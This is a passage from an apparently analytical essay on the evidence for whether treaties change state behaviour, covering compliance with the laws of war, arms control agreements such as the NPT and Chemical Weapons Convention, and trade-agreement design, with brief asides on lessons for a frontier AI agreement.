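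The evidence is better for prisoners, civilians, the wounded and cultural property. On these issues, each side's conduct was on average about a third of a level better when both had ratified than when neither had. But only 47 pairs had no ratification on either side, and those pairs may have differed in other ways.

Democracies that had ratified a treaty committed fewer violations than democracies that had not. For other governments, ratifying made little difference unless the enemy had ratified too. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow describes a democracy's ratification as a signal that it intends to comply. If so, part of the difference arises because the democracies that ratified were already more inclined to comply, though the signal could still be useful if it persuaded an enemy to show restraint.

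### Violations that nobody ordered

Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by ceasefires, conduct at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. The difference between the first and last was about one level of compliance, larger than any other effect Morrow estimated.

His explanation is that soldiers can break some rules without orders. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner, but soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it. When soldiers break a rule without orders, the enemy can't easily tell whether the violation was government policy, which makes reciprocity difficult.

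Suppose two armies each execute a prisoner whenever the other kills one. If a soldier in the first army shoots a prisoner against orders, the second army executes a prisoner in response, the first retaliates, and the killing continues although neither government wanted it. The armies could prevent this by ignoring isolated killings, but then a government could order a few and blame undisciplined soldiers. Clear rules and courts-martial help, because a government that punishes its own soldiers gives the enemy a reason not to retaliate.

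However, the coders attributed 57 of the 61 cases of noncompliance, the worst conduct, to state policy rather than to unordered violations. Clear rules had less effect than Morrow expected. When both sides had ratified, states responded about as strongly to disputed violations as to definite ones, but with only ten disputed cases, this is weak evidence.

In frontier AI, reciprocity would probably work better for rules on very large training projects, which need approval from senior leaders, than for rules any small team could break.

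### Why armies have seldom used gas

At least one side used chemical or biological weapons in 23 of the 102 pairs of enemies, and both sides did in nine. Many of these cases come from the First World War. In April 1915, Germany released chlorine on the Western Front and argued that this was legal because the Hague declaration banned only projectiles that spread gas, and the chlorine came from cylinders. Germany and its Western enemies later fired gas shells, which clearly broke the declaration.

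Some later users had little reason to fear retaliation. Japan used gas against China from 1937, when China had no chemical weapons to respond with. Iraq began using mustard gas against Iran in 1983, although both countries had joined the 1925 protocol. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975, yet it did not use gas against Germany or Japan in the Second World War. Fear of retaliation explains these cases better than a legal promise does.

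The record also overstates restraint. The coders assumed that any state could have made chemical weapons, so a small army that had none, and perhaps never considered using them, counted as fully compliant. Gas is also an awkward weapon, because the wind can blow it back. The protocol may still have helped by making any use of gas, however small, a clear violation. It did not ban stockpiles, which governments agreed to destroy under a separate treaty.

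### Did ratification save civilians?

*Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) estimated how many civilians each side intentionally killed in wars between states from 1900 to 2003. It found no evidence that members of the Hague or Geneva conventions killed fewer civilians than other states did, even when the members were democracies or both sides had joined.

The kind of war mattered more. States killed more civilians in long wars, wars for expansive aims such as conquest, wars of attrition (where each side tries to wear the other down) and wars against guerrillas. Valentino and colleagues argue that governments kill civilians when they expect this to force an early surrender or damage the enemy's war economy. Geoffrey Wallace, who studied the abuse of prisoners in wars between states, likewise emphasized the kind of war, along with the captor's political system.

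This null result does not directly contradict Morrow's findings, because his main analysis combined eight issues, and compliance was worst on the treatment of civilians. If ratification mainly helped prisoners and the wounded, he could find an effect even though Valentino and colleagues found none for civilians.

The measures also capture different changes. Suppose an army would kill 100,000 civilians without a treaty and 60,000 with one. Morrow would probably score both as noncompliance, although the death count would be 40 percent lower with the treaty. If the army instead stopped torturing and robbing civilians but killed just as many, his score might improve while the death count stayed the same.

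The two studies also tested different effects. Morrow mainly tested whether ratification made enemies respond more strongly to each other's conduct, while Valentino and colleagues tested whether treaty members killed fewer civilians on average. Stronger reciprocity could reduce killing when both sides start with restraint and increase it when one side starts with a massacre. A treaty could therefore affect many wars but barely change the average number of civilians killed.

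Comparing members with non-members could also miss an effect that works through other states. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Prorok and Appel 2014) argued that armies are more likely to spare civilians when they expect pressure from democracies outside the war. *Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War* (Appel and Prorok 2018) found that states killed fewer civilians when countries that had ratified treaties against targeting civilians held more of the influence among their allies and trading partners. A state that depends on such countries for weapons or trade could lose that support if it massacred civilians.

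A treaty could plausibly work this way without retaliation by the enemy. But states do not choose their allies and trading partners at random, and those with many law-abiding partners may also have had less reason to attack civilians. Ratification also spread over the century, so the result may partly reflect other changes in how states fought.

### Can law be separated from fear of retaliation?

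Nobody can observe how much the same enemies would have restrained each other without a treaty, and estimating it is very hard when each side reacts to the other. Suppose army A would commit 8 violations without provocation and army B would commit 2, and each also commits one more for every two by its enemy. A ends up committing 12 violations and B commits 8. Two armies that ignored each other but meant to commit 12 and 8 violations would leave the same record. An instrumental variable could distinguish these explanations, but it would have to affect one army's conduct without directly affecting the other's, and few facts about an enemy meet that condition.

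If fear of retaliation completely deters both armies, neither commits violations, and the record looks the same as if neither had wanted to commit any. Morrow acknowledges that he cannot tell from the data how often this happens. Deterrence may therefore succeed more often than the visible cases of retaliation suggest.

The number of independent cases is also smaller than the number of observations. Morrow's main model has 1,066 observations because it counts each of 533 pairs of enemies twice, once from each side. Many pairs come from the same war, so one government's decision to use gas can appear several times. Valentino and colleagues still found no effect of ratification when they excluded the two world wars.

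Some armies kept to the rules even though the enemy was committing frequent major violations and retaliation was possible. Morrow found only about seven such cases. Most involved the wounded, including the treatment of enemy wounded by UN forces in Korea and by Israel in 1973. Fear of reprisals cannot easily explain this restraint, since the enemy was already breaking the rule. Law may have contributed, but so may military discipline or public opinion at home. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* tested the role of public opinion in a survey experiment and found qualified support for the idea that democracies comply when they expect the enemy to do the same.

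Newer wars offer little chance to compare states that ratified the 1949 Geneva conventions with states that didn't, because every state has now ratified them. Russia and Ukraine are both members, yet Nasu (2025) describes Russian forces attacking civilians indiscriminately and deporting children. We don't know how Russia would have fought without the conventions.

In the Second World War, the German army treated Western prisoners far better than Soviet ones. Germany had ratified the 1929 convention on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not, which fits Morrow's theory. But the Nazi government also considered Slavs racially inferior and was fighting to destroy the Soviet state, so it might have killed Soviet prisoners on a huge scale even if the Soviet Union had ratified.

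## Have arms control treaties limited weapons?

Governments have destroyed many weapons under arms control treaties, but it is hard to know how many they would have kept without the treaties. The most complete statistical evidence is about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which probably kept some governments from seeking nuclear weapons, though the size of that effect is very uncertain.

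A large statistical study of a treaty needs many states, both members and non-members, and few arms control treaties allow that comparison. The treaties that limited American and Russian missiles had two main parties, while nearly every state has joined the ban on chemical weapons. Governments also hide their weapons programs, so researchers can't be sure who had one. The 2022 review's null result for security treaties is therefore weak evidence that they fail.

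### Why states agree to so few limits

Selection begins before anyone signs an arms control treaty, because governments negotiate limits on only some kinds of weapon. Two rivals that both hold back could keep the same balance of power at a lower cost, yet they seldom agree to do so. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see how to attack the country. Fear of cheating alone would not fully explain it, because without this risk each state could let the other's inspectors look anywhere.

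In their model, a state keeps a promise not to build a weapon if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapon succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. G is the gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. S is the reward for keeping the promise, which the state loses if its rival discovers the attempt. The rival also finds out if the attempt succeeds, so λ also appears on the left. This version leaves out the discount for later payoffs.

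Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 0.1. The right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so the state keeps its promise only if τ is at least one-third. If spies and satellites would notice a third of attempts, the rivals can make a deal without inspections. If they would notice only a tenth, the deal needs inspectors. But inspectors with enough access to raise that share to a third might also learn where the state keeps its other weapons. The rival might then prefer to attack, in which case no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

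Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide from spies. They made no agreement on aircraft or land armies, because a government could quickly convert civilian factories and call up conscripts. Limits on those forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because they would have exposed what its naval minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

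The United States and the Soviet Union limited long-range missiles in 1972, after satellites made it possible to count the silos. The medium-range missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 were mobile and harder to find. American negotiators first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that their own side could not accept them. They later devised a narrower system that used a sensor at a missile factory to recognize banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

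No such compromise emerged in Iraq. By 1996 the government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, mainly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

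These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries, so they are important cases. But three settings can't show how often this problem, rather than hostility or domestic politics, has prevented an agreement. If Coe and Vaynman are right, existing treaties mostly limit weapons that are easy to see or safe to inspect, so the record of those treaties would be a poor guide to a treaty on anything less visible. That could include frontier AI, since the same data centers can serve civilian and military purposes.

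### Who tries to build nuclear weapons?

The NPT entered into force in 1970. It allows the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China to keep nuclear weapons but requires them to negotiate toward disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty itself sets no penalties. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined.

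CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. This is a good compliance record, but it leaves out members that worked toward weapons without producing them while in the treaty. North Korea prepared for its weapons while it was a member, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq, also a member, did some of its secret nuclear work next to buildings that inspectors visited.

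Before 2016, statistical studies disagreed about whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limited the spread of nuclear weapons. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six of 13 studies found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Very few countries have ever sought nuclear weapons, so the studies must rely on many of the same cases and are not 13 independent tests.

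Most of these models did little to correct for selection. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to do so in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, then matched members with similar non-members, treating each country in each year as a separate observation. In the matched data, members had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, 83 percent lower than the 6.65 percent chance for non-members. Members were also significantly less likely to acquire the weapons.

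If the matching worked, this is a very large treaty effect. But it could correct only for traits that Fuhrmann and Lupu had measured. The most important trait is whether a government wants a bomb, and CSIS points out that governments have good reason to hide this. The data therefore can't distinguish a government that never wanted nuclear weapons from one that joined under pressure from its allies and then found that inspections made a secret program too risky.

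A new government may also inherit the treaty from leaders who had no nuclear ambitions. It can leave legally, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans to its enemies. The treaty would then restrain a government that had never chosen to join, and a model that predicts ratification from the previous leaders' preferences could easily fail to capture this effect.

CSIS calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate the most credible so far, but doubts that statistics can ever isolate the NPT's effect. Unmeasured influences would have to be quite strong to reverse the direction of the result. This makes it more likely that the treaty has some effect, but weaker influences could still account for much of the 83 percent.

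### Few programs, and secret ones

Researchers also disagree about when nuclear programs began and ended. Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, complain that researchers rarely check whether using different dates would change their findings.

With so few weapons programs, one correction can change the result. Suppose researchers have 1,000 yearly observations of NPT members and know of a weapons program in ten of them, or 1 percent. If archives then show that another member ran a secret program for ten years, the rate doubles to 2 percent. Such discoveries are probably more likely for members, which have more reason to hide a program because it breaks a promise. If so, the existing data make the treaty look somewhat more effective than it is.

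The measured traits may also be poor guides to what governments want. *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) discusses a test by the political scientist Mark Bell of 31 variables that researchers had used to explain proliferation. Bell checked whether each variable's effect held under different combinations of controls, and whether models built on some cases could predict others. No variable consistently explained or predicted which states sought nuclear weapons.

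This is a problem for matching, because two states may look alike on a dozen such traits and still differ greatly in how much they want nuclear weapons.

Solingen and Malnight favor a different explanation, which Solingen developed in earlier work. Since the 1970s, governments that gave up nuclear ambitions have usually been opening their countries to the world economy. A government that wants foreign trade and investment might cancel its weapons program and join the NPT for the same reason, so membership and restraint would be correlated even if the treaty had no effect. But the treaty may be part of why a nuclear program puts trade and investment at risk.

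Comparing members with non-members can also miss part of the treaty's effect. Kaplow (2014) argues that states judge an agreement partly by its track record, because each gives something up in exchange for the others' restraint. If the NPT's record reassures a country outside it, that country may also decide against seeking nuclear weapons. Kaplow (2015) adds that even agreements that only screen states can be useful. Joining several such agreements can reveal a state's intentions more clearly than joining one, which might reassure a worried neighbor.

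The NPT has probably restrained some governments. Inspections make secret programs riskier, and the best available correction for selection still leaves a large difference. But selection probably accounts for a good deal of the 83 percent reduction.

Iran may soon become only the second country to leave the treaty. After the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026, Iranian members of parliament discussed leaving, Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on November 13. Ten days later, the chair of parliament's national security committee said that parliament could quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026).

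### Counting destroyed weapons

For many other arms treaties, the most quoted evidence is the number of weapons that members destroyed:

| Treaty | Destroyed by members | Status |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | 2,692 missiles | Ended in 2019 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | More than 50,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other items, including some converted to other uses | Russia left in 2023, and NATO members suspended it |
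| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | About 72,000 metric tons of chemical agents | In force, with nearly every state a member |
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | More than 55 million antipersonnel mines | In force, but five European members have left |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | About 1.5 million munitions | In force, but Lithuania left in 2025 |

These counts do not measure the effect of a treaty, because a government may destroy weapons it would have scrapped anyway, or replace the weapons it destroys with others that the treaty allows.

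The number of missiles destroyed under the INF Treaty probably comes closest to measuring a treaty's effect. Many of the missiles were only a few years old, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was likely to scrap them while the other kept its own. But this is a judgment about one case, and there is no group of similar states to check it against. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

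New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia could each deploy. The two governments extended it for five years in February 2021, as the American think tank CSBA notes. The treaty allowed only one extension and expired in February 2026.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Only eight members declared stockpiles, and more than 90 percent of the total belonged to Russia and the United States. International inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

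The total destroyed cannot all be credited to the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Congress ordered the US army to destroy most of its chemical weapons in 1985, more than seven years before governments signed the treaty. Russia was short of money in the 1990s and might have kept its weapons much longer without the treaty and the foreign aid that helped it comply. The eight states with stockpiles are too few for a statistical study of stockpiles, and because nearly every state has joined the treaty, there are almost no non-members to compare with members on other outcomes.

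Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The government declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemicals, all of which had been removed or destroyed by January 2016. But international investigators concluded that Syrian forces later used chlorine several times and sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017.

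Syria complied fully with respect to the stockpile it declared, but it broke the convention's most important rule and had either hidden some sarin or made more. No treaty could have removed its chlorine, which has too many civilian uses. The deal still took a large quantity of nerve agent and its ingredients away from a government at war. The threat of air strikes probably did more to achieve this than Syria's legal promise, though the convention supplied the inspectors and the rules.

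### Landmines and cluster munitions

The Mine Ban Treaty, in force since 1999, bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025) counted 166 members and 31 non-members. The non-members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, which means that many of the world's remaining mines belong to states that never agreed to destroy them.

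Campaigners often cite casualties. Mines and other explosives left over from war killed 1,945 people and injured 4,325 in 2024, the highest total since 2020, according to Al-Monitor (2025). Nearly 90 percent of these casualties were civilians. Most of the increase came from Syria and Myanmar, both outside the treaty. Common Dreams reports 165,724 recorded casualties since 1999, or roughly 6,400 a year, so 2024 was about average.

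Casualty counts are a poor measure of the treaty's effect. People still step on mines that armies laid decades before the treaty. Armed groups, which can't join the treaty, also lay mines. In Syria, casualties can rise because refugees are going home, even if nobody lays another mine. The counts also include casualties from unexploded shells, which the treaty does not ban.

Long wars explain which countries have the most casualties better than treaty membership does. In preliminary figures for 2025 from Landmine Monitor (2026), Syria had 1,602 casualties and Myanmar 745. The next seven countries, from Afghanistan to Colombia, are all members, and they had 1,859 between them.

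More than 50 countries have made antipersonnel mines at some time, but only about a dozen still make them or reserve the right to. Open trade in them has almost stopped, even among many countries outside the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty and the campaign behind it probably contributed to these declines, but the United States had banned its own exports in 1992, five years before governments signed the treaty. In 2024 the United States agreed to send mines to Ukraine, which is a party to the treaty.

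Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They feared an attack by Russia, which had used mines extensively in Ukraine. The treaty requires six months' notice, so their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026.

These exits fit the realist view that states keep such promises only while doing so is easy. But the treaty also seems to have changed what these governments did until they felt seriously threatened. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply, and when it wanted mines again, it gave public notice and waited instead of rearming in secret.

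Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending its obligations until the war ended. Human Rights Watch (2025) considers the suspension unlawful because the treaty's bans also apply during armed conflict. Several member states have also objected.

The cluster munitions convention has a more obvious selection problem. Its members have destroyed all the stocks they declared, but Russia, Ukraine and the United States never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023. If members use fewer cluster munitions than non-members, part of the reason is that states expecting to need them stayed out.

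A statistical study of many states is at least possible for the treaties on mines or cluster munitions, because states joined in different years and some never joined. Researchers would have to control for the threats each state faces, which affect both whether it joins and whether it uses the weapons.

### Tanks and artillery in Europe

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the number of tanks, armored vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Members made most of their cuts by the end of 1995. But the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988, almost two years before governments signed it. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and its successor states could not have afforded to maintain all of its equipment.

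Before the signing, the Soviet army also moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply. If an army with 100 tanks in the treaty area moves 40 of them east and destroys 20, the number in the area falls by 60 percent, but the army still has 80 tanks. The Soviet move still had some value for NATO, because tanks in Siberia could not take part in a surprise attack on Germany.

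All the major armies in the area came under the limits together, so there is no good comparison group outside the treaty. Synthetic control would not help much either, since no mix of countries elsewhere went through the end of the Cold War in the same way. Russia stopped observing the treaty in 2007 and formally left in November 2023, almost two years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Arms exports

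Treaties on arms exports are easier to study statistically, because many countries sell weapons to many buyers every year. In 1998 the European Union adopted a code of conduct under which governments agreed not to export weapons that might be used for repression. It made the code's rules legally binding in 2008. The political scientist Jennifer Erickson compared exports before and after the code and found little sign that concern for human rights had changed which countries EU members sold to.

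The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since December 2014, requires members to refuse a sale if there is an overriding risk that the buyer will use the weapons for serious abuses. Each member judges the risk for itself, so a sale to an abusive buyer does not prove a breach. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would not. Russia has never signed.

Non-members can also make the sales that members refuse. If they do, abusive governments will have as many weapons as before, and comparing the two groups will exaggerate the treaty's effect, as it can when companies reroute investment.

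## Which features of a treaty go with measurable effects?

Trade agreements with more demanding terms tend to raise trade more, and this is the best-supported link between a treaty's design and its results. The evidence is weaker for penalties, complaint procedures and benefits limited to members. But governments choose the features of their treaties, so a feature may seem to work because they use it mainly where they already expect success.

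### Trade benefits that depend on human rights

UN human rights treaties carry no penalties, but some trade agreements let members withhold benefits from a partner that violates human rights. A government that would lose more from such a penalty than it gains from repression may repress less without changing its mind about human rights.

Hafner-Burton, in *Trading Human Rights* (2005), tested this idea on 177 states between 1972 and 2002. She called an agreement's human rights standards "hard" if its benefits formally depended on them, and "soft" otherwise. After controlling for earlier repression, democracy and income, she found that states with hard standards tended to repress less the following year. At the second-worst of five levels of repression, a state with hard standards had roughly an even chance of improving, about 6 percentage points higher than a state without them.

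Hafner-Burton's main estimates don't support her conclusion that hard standards often work and soft ones do not. The two coefficients were almost the same size, at −0.255 for hard standards and −0.265 for soft ones, where a negative number means less repression. Only the first was statistically significant, because the second was less precise. When she measured civil liberties instead, the gap was wider (−0.303 against −0.197) but still small compared with the uncertainty in both numbers.

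Her definition of a trade agreement also included programs in which a rich country offers lower tariffs on its own terms, so the results are not only about treaties. Rich countries also applied the conditions selectively. For example, the United States admitted Côte d'Ivoire to one such program after limited progress on workers' rights, including support for a plan against forced child labor on cocoa farms, even though violations of civil and political rights there were still serious.

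Spilker and Böhmelt argue in *The impact of preferential trade agreements on governmental repression revisited* (2012) that selection could explain the whole result. A government that expects to break a human rights clause can ask for an agreement without one and get the same market access. They contrast the EU's agreement with Chile, which had hard standards, and its agreement with Egypt, which they say did not mention human rights. The Egyptian example is doubtful, because Hafner-Burton lists the EU's agreements with its Mediterranean neighbors among those with hard standards.

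Spilker and Böhmelt coded 249 agreements and first got a result similar to Hafner-Burton's. They then matched observations of countries with hard standards to similar observations of countries without them. The coefficient shrank from −0.318 to −0.058 and was no longer close to statistical significance.

This result does not rule out the original effect. The standard error was 0.250, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.55 to 0.43, which includes both the original effect and zero. Spilker and Böhmelt also matched on trade, democracy and the ratification of human rights treaties, but not on past repression, even though they argue that governments with good records accept these clauses. Their study shows that the original finding is fragile, but penalties may still work.

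Some later evidence fits the idea that penalties matter. According to a footnote in *Empowering your victims*, Donno and Neureiter found in 2018 that human rights clauses in EU agreements were associated with better human rights practices only in countries that depended heavily on EU aid, whose governments had the most to lose from penalties. But this pattern could also arise if the EU gives more aid to governments that are already reforming.

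*Effects of environmental provisions in international trade agreements on businesses and economies* (2024) surveyed 44 papers and concluded that environmental provisions in trade agreements generally help the environment, though the effect depends partly on how well governments enforce them.

Elsewhere, there is little evidence that penalties make treaties more effective. The 2022 review's finding that they do rests on only two treaties, and investor arbitration seems to have attracted little extra investment.

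### Who is hurt when members punish a violator?

Whether a penalty works may depend on who else it hurts. Houskeeper's *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* distinguishes two responses to a breach. In club reciprocity, members deny the violator a benefit and keep it for themselves, as when WTO members raise tariffs on one country's goods. In collective reciprocity, members can respond only by giving up their own efforts, which hurts everyone and may end the treaty.

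An invented example shows why collective reciprocity works badly in large groups. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating on a treaty and lose 40 if the treaty collapsed. In a treaty with five members, one state's cheating might have a 50 percent chance of causing that collapse. The expected loss is then 20, so the state complies. With 50 members, the chance might be 5 percent and the expected loss 2, so the state cheats. If the other members could instead cut off trade worth 15 to the violator, the state would lose 15 by cheating in either treaty, so it would comply in both.

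The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer uses club reciprocity. Its members restrict trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and they pay for developing countries to switch to substitutes. Each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade those chemicals with, which made staying out more expensive. Members of the NPT likewise offer each other help with civilian nuclear power.

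Kyoto's payments for projects that cut emissions in poorer countries could have worked the same way. But a country could receive this money without accepting an emissions target, so the payments gave it no reason to accept one.

The theory is persuasive, but there is little statistical evidence for it. Every country has joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Houskeeper found that the protocol's Kigali Amendment did better than the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement, but European law may explain much of the difference.

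The treaties also address different problems. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerant, but producing almost any export emits some carbon dioxide, so a similar ban would have to cover most of a country's trade. An agreement on frontier AI could use club reciprocity only if its members controlled something that a violator needed, such as advanced chips, and were willing to withhold it.

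### Deep trade agreements

A deep agreement requires states to act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Researchers can't observe this difference directly, so they usually count provisions. A simple index might give an agreement one point for removing nearly all tariffs and one for each additional subject it regulates, such as services, investment or government purchasing.

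Most studies find that deeper agreements raise trade more, according to Herman (2024), in *In Too Deep?*. Herman tested this on manufacturing trade from 1980 to 2016, using a gravity model that included domestic sales. He counted how many of 305 important provisions each agreement contained and divided the agreements into three equal groups. Converted to percentages, his estimates are:

| Number of provisions | Increase in trade between members | 95 percent interval |
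|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33 | 5% | −7% to 17% |
| 34 to 58 | 3% | −5% to 12% |
| 59 or more | 20% | 11% to 31% |

Only the deepest group had a clear effect. But more was not always better. Herman also fitted a curve, in which the number of provisions n changes the logarithm of trade by about

0.00499n − 0.0000389n²

On this curve, an agreement with 65 provisions raises trade by about 17 percent, one with 100 by about 12 percent, and one with 130 has almost no effect. This decline is plausible because some provisions make trade harder. For example, a rule of origin may deny the lower tariff to a product with too many foreign parts, and a food-safety rule may require expensive certificates.

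The turning point is much less certain than the difference between the groups, because a curve of this shape must eventually fall and very few agreements have close to 130 provisions. When Herman looked at 170 industries separately, trade rose and then fell as agreements became deeper in 38 of them, while 96 showed no significant pattern.

Fontagné, Rocha and colleagues (2022) sorted 278 trade agreements by ambition and simulated the effect of deepening them. They estimated that this could raise world trade by 5 percent and world output by 1 percent. The simulation assumes that the extra provisions would work as well for countries that have so far chosen to do without them as for those that adopted them, so estimates like these call for caution.

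That assumption may be wrong. Companies that buy parts from another country have a strong reason to lobby for a deep agreement with it, and trade between future partners is often growing before they sign. Companies preparing for the agreement may cause some of that growth, but some would probably have happened anyway.

### Escape clauses, precise goals and the number of members

An escape clause lets a government temporarily suspend a promise, for instance when a surge of imports threatens an industry. It could make a treaty more effective, because governments may promise more if they know they can get relief, and a government in trouble doesn't have to leave the treaty. It could also make the treaty less effective by giving governments an easy excuse not to keep their promises.

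It is hard to tell which effect is larger, because escape clauses seldom vary on their own. Baccini, Dür and Elsig found in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* that deep trade agreements usually contain more flexibility, though the link is weaker among democracies. A study that looked only at escape clauses might therefore credit them with an increase in trade that came from the deeper promises accompanying them.

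Precision seems to achieve little without a binding obligation, even though a precise rule should be easier to enforce than a vague one, since everyone can see when a state has broken it. In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for goals that were specific and ambitious but not legally binding, like the Paris Agreement's limit of 1.5°C of warming. They found such goals in 80 treaties, which they grouped into eight areas of cooperation.

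The goals could have changed policy in only two of the eight cases, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer, and even there they mostly encouraged governments that already wanted to act. This conclusion relies partly on how Benveniste and colleagues read the history of each case. It also doesn't cover precise goals that are binding, which they deliberately left out.

The 2022 review suggested that treaties negotiated in smaller groups do better, perhaps because large groups weaken the text. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* cites a study by Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff that found that agreements that began with more members tended to be deeper on paper. The study used a sample of agreements collected by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos.

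Climate negotiations fit the first view better. The Doha Amendment of 2012 raised the average target for countries with Kyoto commitments from about 3 percent below 1990 emissions to about 20 percent, and Japan, Russia, Canada and New Zealand declined to take new targets. If Houskeeper is right, size is mainly a problem under collective reciprocity, where each additional member makes it less likely that one state's cheating will matter. Under club reciprocity, additional members can strengthen the treaty, so an average over both kinds of treaty would be a poor guide to either.

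### Complaints and inspections

Complaint procedures can work without penalties if they produce a public ruling that campaigners can use. States that have joined the covenant on civil and political rights can also let individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, a panel of independent experts whose rulings are not legally binding.

Schoner (2023), in *Naming and Shaming in UN Treaty Bodies*, studied 56 repressive countries that had accepted this procedure, using data on 984 complaints. In years when the committee ruled that a country had violated someone's physical safety, for example by torture, the country's human rights score improved slightly. The score kept this gain in later years but did not improve further. New complaints were not linked to improvement. The link between rulings and improvement was clear only when a third party, such as a campaign group or lawyer, represented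 the victim.

Schoner's comparison relies on the timing of the committee's rulings, which take about four years on average and come at times governments cannot easily predict. This makes it less likely that a government's own plans explain the improvement. Scores also had not begun to rise in the years before a ruling.

The result is still fragile. It lost statistical significance when Schoner controlled for criticism from other organizations, partly because those data cover fewer years. Schoner also reports that rulings in the government's favor had no effect, but there were too few of them to show much. Cases about physical safety produced only 14, compared with 398 rulings against governments.

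Comparing countries that accept complaints with countries that refuse them would be far less reliable. *Empowering your victims*, also by Schoner, found that repressive governments were most likely to accept complaints when they depended on trade with the EU and faced weak courts and legislatures at home. These governments may have accepted the procedure because it could do them little harm.

Nuclear inspections are harder to evaluate. All NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept them, so comparing members with non-members only estimates the combined effect of the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the inspections and the help with nuclear power.

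Since 1997, states have also been able to accept wider inspections under an Additional Protocol. Researchers could compare states that accepted with those that didn't, but a government with a secret program has a reason to refuse. Even a large difference between the two groups might therefore reflect which governments chose to refuse rather than any effect of the protocol on what states did.

### Why the same feature can look useful or harmful

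The effect of any feature above is hard to isolate, because negotiators choose features to suit the problem and the states involved. Spilker and Böhmelt argue that governments may accept strong enforcement where they already expect to comply. Governments may also demand it where they expect others to cheat. According to research by Koremenos, cited by Houskeeper, about half of international agreements have a procedure for settling disputes, and these tend to be agreements that states have a reason to break. An agreement on radio frequencies hardly needs such a procedure, since a state that ignores it gets interference on its own broadcasts.

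These two habits bias the results in opposite directions. Suppose states comply 80 percent of the time with treaties on easy problems and 40 percent of the time with treaties on hard ones, and enforcement always adds 10 percentage points. If governments put enforcement only in the easy treaties, compliance will be 90 percent with enforcement and 40 percent without it, so enforcement will seem to add 50 points. If they put it only in the hard treaties, compliance will be 50 percent with enforcement and 80 percent without it, so enforcement will seem to reduce compliance by 30 points.

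Controlling for a treaty's subject helps only a little, because two environmental treaties can differ greatly in how hard they are to obey. Researchers can rarely measure that difficulty independently of how the treaty turned out.

### Comparisons that hold the problem fixed

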